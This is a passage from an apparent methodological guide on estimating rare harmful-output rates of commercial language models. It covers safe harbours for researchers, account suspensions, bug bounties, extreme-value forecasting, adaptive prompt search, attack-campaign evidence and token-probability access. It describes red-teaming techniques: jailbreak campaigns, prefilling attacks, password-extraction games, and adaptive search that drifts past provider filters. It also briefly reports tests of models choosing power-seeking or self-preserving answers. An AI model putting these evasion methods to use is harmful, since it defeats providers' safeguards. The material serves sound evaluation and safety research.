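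The one case the paper describes involved copyright and an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, had published evidence of what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" at Midjourney. The company suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and he had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses. The paper includes no reply from Midjourney, but it quotes the company's terms, which warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

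More recent reports mostly concern ordinary customers. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected Reddit complaints from Claude subscribers who said Anthropic had banned them without warning. Nobody seems to have verified these complaints, and none came from a safety researcher.

Anthropic reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every 30 appeals, according to the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The totals don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to researchers. The low success rate could mean that most of the bans were justified or that a wrongly banned customer has little chance of winning an appeal.

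Even if suspensions are rare, the fear of one can limit what researchers test. Longpre and colleagues spoke informally with people who evaluate AI systems and heard that many wait to see what others have done safely before starting, and that some may choose less dangerous subjects. Their sample left out anyone whom the risk had deterred completely. In a talk on the same proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that researchers without contacts at the leading companies also worry about hurting their chances of a job there.

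### What a closed account does to the sample

If a provider closes an account after 20,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700, however many trials the tester had planned. That is 15 times too high for a tester who wanted to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The bound is still valid if the provider closed the account because the model had just produced something harmful, since the bound depends only on the number of clean trials before the first failure. But if the last response never arrived, the tester can't call the whole test clean. If the provider reopens the account, the tester should count the missing response as a failure. The test can then succeed only if the plan allowed for one failure from the start, with the larger sample this requires.

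Rarer failures need longer tests, which give the provider more occasions to close the account. Suppose each request has the same small chance, *q*, of triggering a suspension. The chance of completing 3/*p* trials is then

e^(−3*q*/*p*)

To have at least an even chance of finishing, the tester needs the chance of suspension per request, *q*, to be below about 0.23 times the failure rate, *p*. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, that means a chance of suspension below about one in 430,000 per request. Real monitoring probably looks for patterns across many requests, which would make the risk rise as the test goes on. A tester looking for failures this rare is unlikely to finish unnoticed, so getting permission is part of obtaining a large enough sample.

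Blocked requests also reduce what a test can show. A tester can count a blocked request as a trial without a failure for the whole product, but not for the model, because the model may never have received the request or may have produced a harmful response that a filter removed.

For example, a tester sends 300,000 requests, the provider blocks 3,000 of them, and the other 297,000 produce no failures. The upper bound depends on the claim:

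| What the claim covers | How to count the 3,000 blocks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The product, with its filters | As clean trials | 1 in 100,000 |
| The model, on requests that pass an input filter | Leave them out | 1 in 99,000 |
| The model, on all the requests | As possible failures | 1 in 97 |

The middle row is correct only if the filter acts on the request before the model responds. If the filter checks responses instead, the blocked ones are the most likely to be failures, so excluding them removes what the tester is looking for. If 30 of the 3,000 blocked responses were harmful, the model's failure rate would be one in 10,000, about ten times the bound in the middle row. An outsider who doesn't know which kind of filter caused each block can claim only the result in the first or last row.

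Enforcement is likely to be strictest for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's real-time safeguards cover selected high-risk areas, and the company offers verification programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Testers would also want to rule out even very low failure rates in those subjects. If the 20,000 trials completed before the suspension included only 200 requests about weapons, the bound for weapons is 1 in 67. The combined bound of 1 in 6,700 applies to the whole mixture of requests, and quoting it for weapons alone would be badly misleading.

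### A legal and a technical safe harbour

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with two parts.

The legal part is a promise not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the two American laws, waive any terms of service that forbid it and, if someone else sued the researcher, confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, the researcher would test only permitted systems, protect other people's data, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The group insisted that the developer shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

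This promise would not have helped Southen much, because Midjourney could stop his research without going to court. A court judges conduct afterwards and can consider the researcher's purpose, but a provider can close an account as soon as its monitoring detects something suspicious. A legal safe harbour also does not change criminal law, which in some places prohibits knowingly generating certain content, especially images, whatever the purpose.

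The technical part covers researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal and reopen accounts closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research just because the findings might go against its interests.

Longpre and colleagues sketched how a safe harbour could work. Before starting, a researcher registers their name, institution, API key (the code that identifies an account), subject and timetable. If monitoring flags the account, the developer looks for a registration and can suspend the account immediately if there is none. If the researcher has registered, the developer checks whether the institution is on an agreed list, whether the requests match the plan and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. It can still suspend the account, but must then contact the institution and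 give its reasons. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

Thirty days is a long interruption for a test of one model version, so the first check matters more than the appeal. A tester who needs a very large sample would also want to register the number of requests, which the sketch leaves out, because a developer that expects 300,000 requests in a given week is less likely to mistake them for an attack.

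### What has changed since 2024

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought this was the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbour, although there was still some doubt about which activities it covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on their work, concluded that none of the seven developers they reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

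In late 2025, OpenAI still promised safe harbour for "model issues research" in its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform for bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). OpenAI also stated that these rules took precedence over other agreements that conflicted with them. That might protect a tester against the ban on unsolicited safety testing in the 2026 usage policies, but it would be rash to rely on that reading to send 300,000 dangerous requests without asking OpenAI first.

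Both companies have since put money into finding failures, mostly common ones. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. One category covers attacks in which text from a third party takes control of a user's agent, and an attack qualifies only if it works at least 50 percent of the time. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs could not qualify, although it might under a looser category for agents that cause material harm. The public program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI accepts them in private programs that researchers must apply to join. One pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

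Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models, which the company handles through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Testers apply to join, and those accepted get free access to a model for testing. The company is looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work reliably on almost any request. Schemes like these reward testers only for finding a way through the safeguards, so a tester who sends a million requests without finding one isn't paid.

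Researcher access programmes suit measurement better. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program*, successful applicants receive credits for a single organisation's account, which they can share among their team. A tester should ask whether acceptance also counts as the prior authorisation that the usage policy requires for jailbreaking.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes further and adjusts the safeguards for approved users. However, the usage policy "still applies in full" after approval, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Results from an approved account would reflect the adjusted safeguards, so a tester can't present them as the failure rate for the general public.

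HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many firms, launched a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026 that other companies can adopt (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith research from its terms of service on a limited basis and not to sue or report the researcher. A suspended researcher could cite the exemption in an appeal, but the company does not promise to keep the account open or to reopen it. The safe harbour applies only to the adopting company's own systems. It also covers research that the tester reports to the company, so a tester who finds no failures should report that too.

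American law has changed only a little. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour. Security researchers have one under section 1201, and federal policy protects them from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but someone who studies bias or dangerous advice may not count as a security researcher. Stanford HAI urged policymakers in a brief to prioritise a safe harbour for good-faith research.

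### The case against exemptions

Anyone can claim to be a researcher. If 1 percent of the customers Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 had made that claim, the company would have had 14,500 cases to investigate. A real researcher can also be careless or have an API key stolen. And the purpose of a request doesn't change what is in the answer. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, the provider no longer controls them.

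Supporters might reply that a tester can leave all the filters in place and ask only that the provider not close the account. That is a much smaller exemption, and it suits a test of the public product, but it is still risky because an attacker needs repeated attempts just as much as a tester measuring the failure rate does. An attacker whose prompt works once in 10,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of success in 10,000 attempts, but only a 0.5 percent chance if the account closes after 50.

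Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour is distinguishing researchers from malicious users, and that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study. They suggest checking researchers both before and after a test. Universities and other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, and each institution could have its own API key so that the developer can trace misuse to it. Longpre and colleagues cite research on Facebook data, for which the University of Michigan acted as intermediary. After the test, the developer or an independent reviewer could compare what the researcher sent with the registered plan. Gorijavolu and colleagues want similar protection for tests of consumer health chatbots, with audit logs and rate limits as conditions. Anthropic already combines both kinds of check in its cyber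 programme, which requires participants to let the company retain data so that it can watch for misuse, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

Vetting also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues heard that contacts at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its programmes and that some applicants never got an answer. They wanted outside bodies to choose the testers, because a developer that chooses its own can leave out its critics.

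For most harms, these replies seem good enough. Posing as a named researcher at a known institution, with a registered plan and a complete log, would be a poor way to get help with fraud, and one more fraudulent letter does limited damage. The replies are weaker for biological and chemical weapons, because a later review can't take back leaked instructions. In those areas, a developer has good reason to refuse even an honest tester an ordinary outside account and to insist on tighter arrangements.

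### Before sending the first request

A tester can do most of the work of keeping an account open before the test begins.

1. Read the terms for the exact route (app, API or cloud provider) and save a dated copy. OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, so a test planned that summer could have started under different rules.

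2. Ask the provider for written permission. The request should name the institution, the account, the model version, the harmful subjects, the number of requests and the dates, and state whether the test will use jailbreaks. It helps to have a named contact who can explain the traffic to the provider's monitoring team.

3. Find out who else uses the account. A suspension can cut off a whole organisation, including colleagues who have nothing to do with the test. If the project needs its own account, set it up with the provider's knowledge.

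4. Consult the institution's lawyers and ethics board. A company's permission doesn't make illegal content legal.

5. Plan for an early end. Calculate the bound for each subject if the test stops after a tenth or a half of the trials, and mix the subjects in random order so that the completed trials are a fair sample of the plan. Save every response outside the provider's system as it arrives, along with the time and any error message.

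6. Decide in advance how to count blocked requests and missing responses, and which of the possible claims the test is meant to support.

7. Agree on what to do after a warning. The tester should pause, contact the provider and, if the provider suspends the account, use the appeals process. Moving to another account would probably break the terms and would make it harder to argue that the research was in good faith.

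8. Have an alternative in case the provider refuses or never replies. The tester can limit the test to subjects that the terms clearly allow, or study a model that anyone can download, where there is no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. The failure rate of a downloaded model doesn't carry over to a closed one, but it can show whether the prompts and the grader work.

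## Getting more evidence from ordinary queries

Suppose a tester has permission, an open account and enough money for 100,000 queries. If the prompts are drawn at random and none produces a failure, the result rules out a failure rate above about one in 33,000. To learn about rarer failures with the same budget, the tester has to get more information from each query than pass or fail, or choose better queries. Several methods do this using only the model's inputs and outputs. Each relies on an assumption instead of additional trials, so a tester should report its results separately from the upper bound obtained by random sampling.

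### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model may refuse two prompts even though their elicitation probabilities (the chance that each produces the failure) are 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues use such differences to forecast failures that a small test would miss. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set, estimate how fast the highest values rise as prompts get rarer, and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts. They mainly forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.

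The method has five steps.

1. Draw *M* prompts at random and measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of each.

2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). The score is about −1.9 when *p* is one in 1,000, −0.8 at 10 percent and 0.4 at 50 percent. A probability can't go above 1, but the score has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never predicts an impossible value.

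3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a rarity. The *i*-th highest has a rarity of *i*/(*M* + 1).

4. Fit a straight line, ln(rarity) = *aψ* + *b*, to the ten points by ordinary least squares.

5. For *n* prompts, set the rarity to 1/*n*. The forecast score is *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and the forecast probability is *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The original paper prints the formula for the forecast score with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from its own line. It also leaves out the formula for rarity. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out that formula from one of the original paper's graphs.

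In this invented example, a tester has measured 999 prompts. These are the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | −1.36 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.2% | −1.49 | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 0.9% | −1.55 | 1 in 333 |
| 4 | 0.7% | −1.60 | 1 in 250 |
| 5 | 0.6% | −1.63 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 0.5% | −1.67 | 1 in 167 |
| 7 | 0.45% | −1.69 | 1 in 143 |
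| 8 | 0.4% | −1.71 | 1 in 125 |
| 9 | 0.35% | −1.73 | 1 in 111 |
| 10 | 0.3% | −1.76 | 1 in 100 |

The fitted line is ln(rarity) = −5.97*ψ* − 15.07. It gives a worst-query risk of 7 percent for 10,000 prompts, 16 percent for 100,000 and 29 percent for a million, although no prompt in the test had a risk above 2 percent.

A single prompt can change the forecast a great deal. If the top prompt had an elicitation probability of 4 percent instead of 2, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would double to 33 percent.

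### Why the points should lie on a line

Extreme value theory is the part of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. One of its main theorems concerns the maximum of many independent draws. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the maximum exceeds a value *x* is

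1 − exp(−exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. When *x* is large, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−*ε*) is about *ε* when *ε* is tiny, the whole expression is about exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*). Its logarithm is −*x*/*β* + *μ*/*β*, a straight line in *x*. A single draw exceeds a very high value less often than the maximum of *m* draws does, by a factor of about *m*. That shifts the line without bending it, so the scores of individual prompts should follow a line too.

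The theorem doesn't say which of the three forms applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Searching more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so its result might improve in a similar way. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line is right. Schwarzer and Niekum add that some distributions whose maxima approach a Gumbel, including the normal distribution, have curved tails on this plot. A line may fit ten neighbouring points well and still become inaccurate when extended over several orders of magnitude.

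### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of their 19 dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, to write 100,000 prompts asking for the information. They removed prompts that already contained the key part of the answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

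The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 percent and the average cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

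A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did worse. This is equivalent to assuming that −ln *p* has a log-normal distribution. The method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

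Even a perfect estimate would usually turn out too low, because the line estimates the value that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and the worst of *n* prompts has a 63 percent chance of being above that value. The right benchmark for underestimates is therefore arguably 63 percent, not the 50 percent that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. Their method underestimated 34 percent of the time, which suggests that it tends to forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum reach the same conclusion mathematically, finding that with ten points and this formula for rarity, chance variation alone pushes the forecast up on average.

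The method also worked for prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, about 15 percent. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when free to act.

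### Forecasting by repeated sampling

Nearly all of these results used token probabilities. A black-box tester has to estimate each elicitation probability by repeated sampling instead.

Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a response as a failure if it contained a keyword. They used 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts. Their errors are hard to compare with those for fixed sentences, because probabilities large enough to estimate by counting failures vary over a narrower range.

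That experiment took at least a million responses. At the batch prices given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, a million short chats would cost about $11,000. But most of the responses were used to check the forecasts, which an ordinary tester doesn't have to do. Testing 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, or 100,000 responses in total, would cost about $1,100.

A bigger problem than cost is that forecasting by repeated sampling requires observed failures. With 100 responses to a prompt, the lowest nonzero elicitation probability a tester can record is 1 percent, and a probability of zero has no score because ln 0 is undefined. The method needs ten scores, so at least ten prompts have to fail. It is useful when some prompts already fail occasionally and the tester wants to predict how often the worst prompt in a much larger set will fail. A tester who sees no failures in 100,000 responses has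 no scores to plot and can't use the method to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

Counting failures also adds noise, and picking the ten highest counts biases the estimates upward. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 1 percent. By chance, three or four of them will produce at least five failures in 100 responses. The top ten estimates will appear to rise steeply, and the line will predict probabilities far higher than any prompt has. To avoid this, the tester can choose the top prompts from one set of responses and measure them again with a new set.

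Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling prompts that are unlikely to be among them, though they didn't test this. A tester might send each of 1,000 prompts 50 times, keep the 50 prompts with the most failures, and send each of those another 450 times. That takes 72,500 responses, instead of the 500,000 needed to send every prompt 500 times. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10 percent would almost certainly fail at least once in the first round. A prompt at 1 percent would have a 61 percent chance of showing no failures and would probably be dropped, so the shortcut suits tests in which the riskiest prompts fail fairly often.

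Better estimates of each prompt's probability could also improve the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimator for this, but that estimator gives the chance of one particular token under greedy decoding, a much narrower event than a harmful response.

### Where the forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum have published the most thorough check of the method so far. They took real prompts that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the result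 was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts produced larger underestimates.

They divide the forecast's error into three parts. Chance variation usually pushes the forecast up, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. The third part arises when real use contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack, which always makes the forecast too low.

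They showed the third with an experiment in which a system prompt gave a model a password and told it never to reveal it, and users tried to extract it. About three in every 1,000 user prompts had an ending that a search program had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 had a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. When the test set contained none, the fitted line described the ordinary prompts well but did not predict the failures caused by the optimised ones. The same would happen with a model that fails only when a prompt contains one odd phrase.

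As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast, but an outsider can't retrain a closed model. An outsider can still check the forecast on data already collected, for example by using 100 of 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of the other 900. A large error would reveal a badly curved tail. An accurate forecast would give no evidence about a kind of prompt missing from all 1,000.

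The forecast also depends on the test prompts being like real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the distributions of scores in testing and in real use can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount at the very top. A tester who assumes, as before, that no kind of prompt is more than 100 times as common in real use as in the test can allow for this by forecasting for 100 times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 16 to 43 percent, but it requires extrapolating two orders of magnitude further.

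In a less demanding test, Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30 percent of them to predict the chance that at least one of the rest would exceed a given harm probability. The predictions closely matched the results, but the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the starting set, and both sets contained rewordings of the same requests. Their estimates also required access to the models' weights.

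Jones and colleagues say their tests cover at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 spans 6.4 orders of magnitude, more than twice as far as anyone has checked. They list uncertainty estimates as future work, so the method produces a single best guess with no stated confidence. The forecast seems most useful as a warning. A high predicted worst-query risk is a good reason to collect more data, but a low one is weak grounds for calling a model safe.

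### Moving queries towards the near misses

A tester who can grade how bad each response is, not only whether it failed, can use near misses to choose the next prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) did this for extremely long responses, which waste a provider's computing power. Their software turns a list of random numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens, and a small change in the numbers gives a related prompt. They estimated how often such prompts produced responses of at least 20,000 tokens.

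In their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, for example, they sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. Starting from the 100 prompts that produced those responses, they made small random changes and kept only changes whose responses stayed above 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and after another round the cutoff was 8,118. In the last set, built from the prompts above that cutoff, 33.5 percent of responses reached 20,000 tokens. Each cutoff kept a tenth of the prompts, so the estimated chance that a random prompt gets a response that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

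The run took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response, and producing 20 would have taken about 60,000 prompts. On four combinations of open models and behaviours, the average of five runs agreed with an estimate from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of rates those comparisons covered.

For harmful content, the main difficulty is finding a score that rises smoothly, as response length does. Most responses to a dangerous request are plain refusals. On the five-step scale that Angell and colleagues used, nearly all responses would score zero, so the top tenth would be tied and the method would have no direction to follow. A tester would need a finer score, perhaps for how much usable detail a response gives, and prompts that score slightly higher would have to be closer to real failures.

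The prompts are also a problem because they are artificial strings, and using a different small model to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models, not as estimates of failure rates in real use. On Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts but only about 30 percent in the last round, because the method shifted towards prompts that the filter allowed. The calculation also assumes that each prompt always gets the same response, which was true of the open models, which ran with greedy decoding, but not of the commercial ones.

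Testers can also shift queries from one source of prompts to another. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester choosing between two attack-writing models, one 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other, based on forecasts from small samples. The forecasts picked the better model in 63 percent of 223 cases, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. They did better when the choice mattered more, picking correctly in 79 percent of cases where the worst-query risk the two models would find differed by more than a factor of 100.

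### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

As described earlier, the value of an unsuccessful attack campaign depends on how well the campaign tells unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur calls this discrimination and measures it in bits. One bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a campaign succeeds with probability *q*₁ against an unsafe model and *q*₀ against an acceptable one, a campaign that finds nothing provides

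log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] bits

This is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio described earlier. In Kaur's example, *q*₁ is 90 percent and *q*₀ is 10 percent, so one unsuccessful campaign gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A random prompt that produces no failure gives only 0.00072 bits for distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Matching the campaign would take about 4,400 such prompts.

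The table applies the formula to other success rates. All of them, including Kaur's, are illustrations and not measurements of any real attack.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Bits from one unsuccessful campaign | Equivalent random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 4,400 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.32 | 3,200 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.99 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 800 |
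| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

An unsuccessful attack is reassuring mainly when the attack nearly always works on unsafe models. One campaign might break 50 percent of unsafe models and almost no acceptable ones, while another breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 50 percent of acceptable ones. If both find nothing, the first provides less than half as much evidence that the model is acceptable as the second does, despite causing fewer false alarms.

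In the last column, an "unsafe" model is one that both fails on one random prompt in 1,000 and gives in to 90 percent of campaigns, but real models may do one without the other. Campaigns may also save little money, because 4,400 short chats with Opus 5.5 cost less than $100 at list price, about the same as two hours of a person's time at $50 an hour. Campaigns compare better when failures are rarer. Getting the same 3.17 bits of evidence to tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in two million takes 4.4 million random prompts, which would cost about $97,000.

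### Measuring an attack on a reference model

A positive control is a trial run on a reference model already known to have the dangerous behaviour. It gives the campaign's success rate against an unsafe model. The success rate against an acceptable model is harder to measure because the tester first has to know that some model is acceptable. If the tester can only put an upper limit on that rate, Kaur advises using the limit, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

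Small trials leave both rates very uncertain. If a campaign succeeds in 18 of 20 runs against the unsafe reference model and 2 of 20 against the acceptable one, the observed rates are 90 and 10 percent, as in Kaur's example. But the 95 percent lower bound on the first rate is 72 percent, and the upper bound on the second is 28 percent. Using those bounds, an unsuccessful campaign gives 1.3 bits, equivalent to about 1,900 random prompts, instead of 3.17 bits.

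Outsiders can't normally get a developer's own reference models. They might instead use an older version of the same model that failed more often, or an open model with its safety training removed. The open model is a poor test of attacking skill if it answers every request, because even an unskilled attacker will succeed. The reference model should hold up under ordinary requests and fail only under the kind of pressure the campaign is meant to apply.

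The password game that Schwarzer and Niekum used suggests a safer way to practise. A tester can plant a harmless secret in the system prompt, run the campaign against it, and count how often the model reveals it, without asking for anything dangerous. This may help to find faults in the attack software and the grader. But skill at extracting a password may not transfer to weapon instructions, so the tester can't assume the success rate would be the same for both.

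Even a well-measured attack campaign doesn't establish how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model may resist every campaign and still give one user in 100,000 dangerous medical advice in reply to an innocent question. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong inputs.

For the same reason, the prompts in a campaign can't count towards the random sample, so a tester who wants to make both kinds of claim has to divide the queries before starting. Suppose the tester has 100,000 queries. If 80,000 are used for random prompts and none produces a failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about one in 27,000 for the set of prompts they were drawn from. The other 20,000 are enough for 40 independent campaigns of 500 queries each. If none of the campaigns succeeds, the tester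 can say with 95 percent confidence that this kind of attacker succeeds less than about 7 percent of the time.

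## Reducing the number of queries with deeper access

A tester who can see more than a model's responses can sometimes learn from one query what would otherwise take millions. The simplest extra information is the probability the model gives each token, which commercial APIs return for some models. A tester with deeper access can run an altered copy of the model that fails more often, but ordinary customers can't change a closed model's internals.

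### Token probabilities

The probability of a specific response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a harmful sentence is 12 tokens long. The model nearly always starts with a refusal, so the sentence's first token has a probability of one in 100,000. Once the response has started that way, each of the other 11 tokens has a probability of 80 percent. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.00001 × 0.8¹¹, or about one in 1.2 million. A tester would have to sample about 3.5 million responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. With full access to token probabilities, the tester can instead run the prompt and the sentence through the model once and read all 12 probabilities.

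This gives only a lower limit on the prompt's elicitation probability, because the model could give the same instructions in other words. If 1,000 different wordings were each as likely as this one, the chance of a harmful response would be about one in 1,200. Besides fixed sentences, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one revealing keyword, given the prompt and the words leading up to it. This is just as quick and gives higher probabilities, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer (prefilling).

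To get an upper limit, a tester could instead add up the probabilities of openings that refuse. If they add up to 99.999 percent, at most one response in 100,000 can start any other way. But a response that starts with a refusal may still go on to help, and the tester would have to sample responses to find out how often that happens.

The calculation is harder for models that reason before answering, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning, which varies between responses. The tester has to sample the reasoning many times, calculate the answer's probability after each sample, and average the results.

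### What commercial APIs return

Users' posts on developer forums suggest that access to logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) through OpenAI's API depends on the model and settings. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. For newer models, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". *GPT-5.1/5.2*, posted in January 2026, reports getting logprobs from both of those models with reasoning turned off, but getting an empty list when the request also asked for answers in a fixed data format.

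In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and learned that Gemini did not support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't cover Gemini's own interface. None of these posts is official documentation, and the companies may have changed their APIs since. A tester can check whether a particular model returns logprobs by sending one request, which costs less than a cent.

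The OpenAI requests in these posts return probabilities for text the model writes, not for a sentence the tester supplies. If the model refuses, the tester sees the probability of each token in the refusal and of the most likely alternatives to it. If the first token of a harmful answer is not among the top 20, the tester knows only that it is no more likely than the twentieth. To see how the model would continue from an unlikely opening, the tester has to prefill the response with that opening.

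The reported probabilities may also differ from the ones the software uses to choose tokens. A setting called top_p limits which tokens can be drawn. At 0.98, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 98 percent, and discards the rest. In the thread on GPT 5.2, a user wrote that OpenAI's API had previously rejected any value other than 0.98, and suspected that it might still be imposing that value without an error message. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. If a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 99.99 percent at the start of a response, a top_p of 0.98 means the model will always choose it, even though a tester relying on the raw probabilities would expect a different first token once in 10,000 responses.

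Charnock and colleagues say token probabilities allow more accurate estimates than sampling alone, though they can also reveal details such as a model's size.

### Importance sampling

Token probabilities work best when the tester knows the exact words to look for. Importance sampling is more general. The tester samples responses from an altered version of the model that fails often, has a grader mark the harmful ones, and then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues use this estimate of a prompt's elicitation probability:

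estimate = (1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *k* responses

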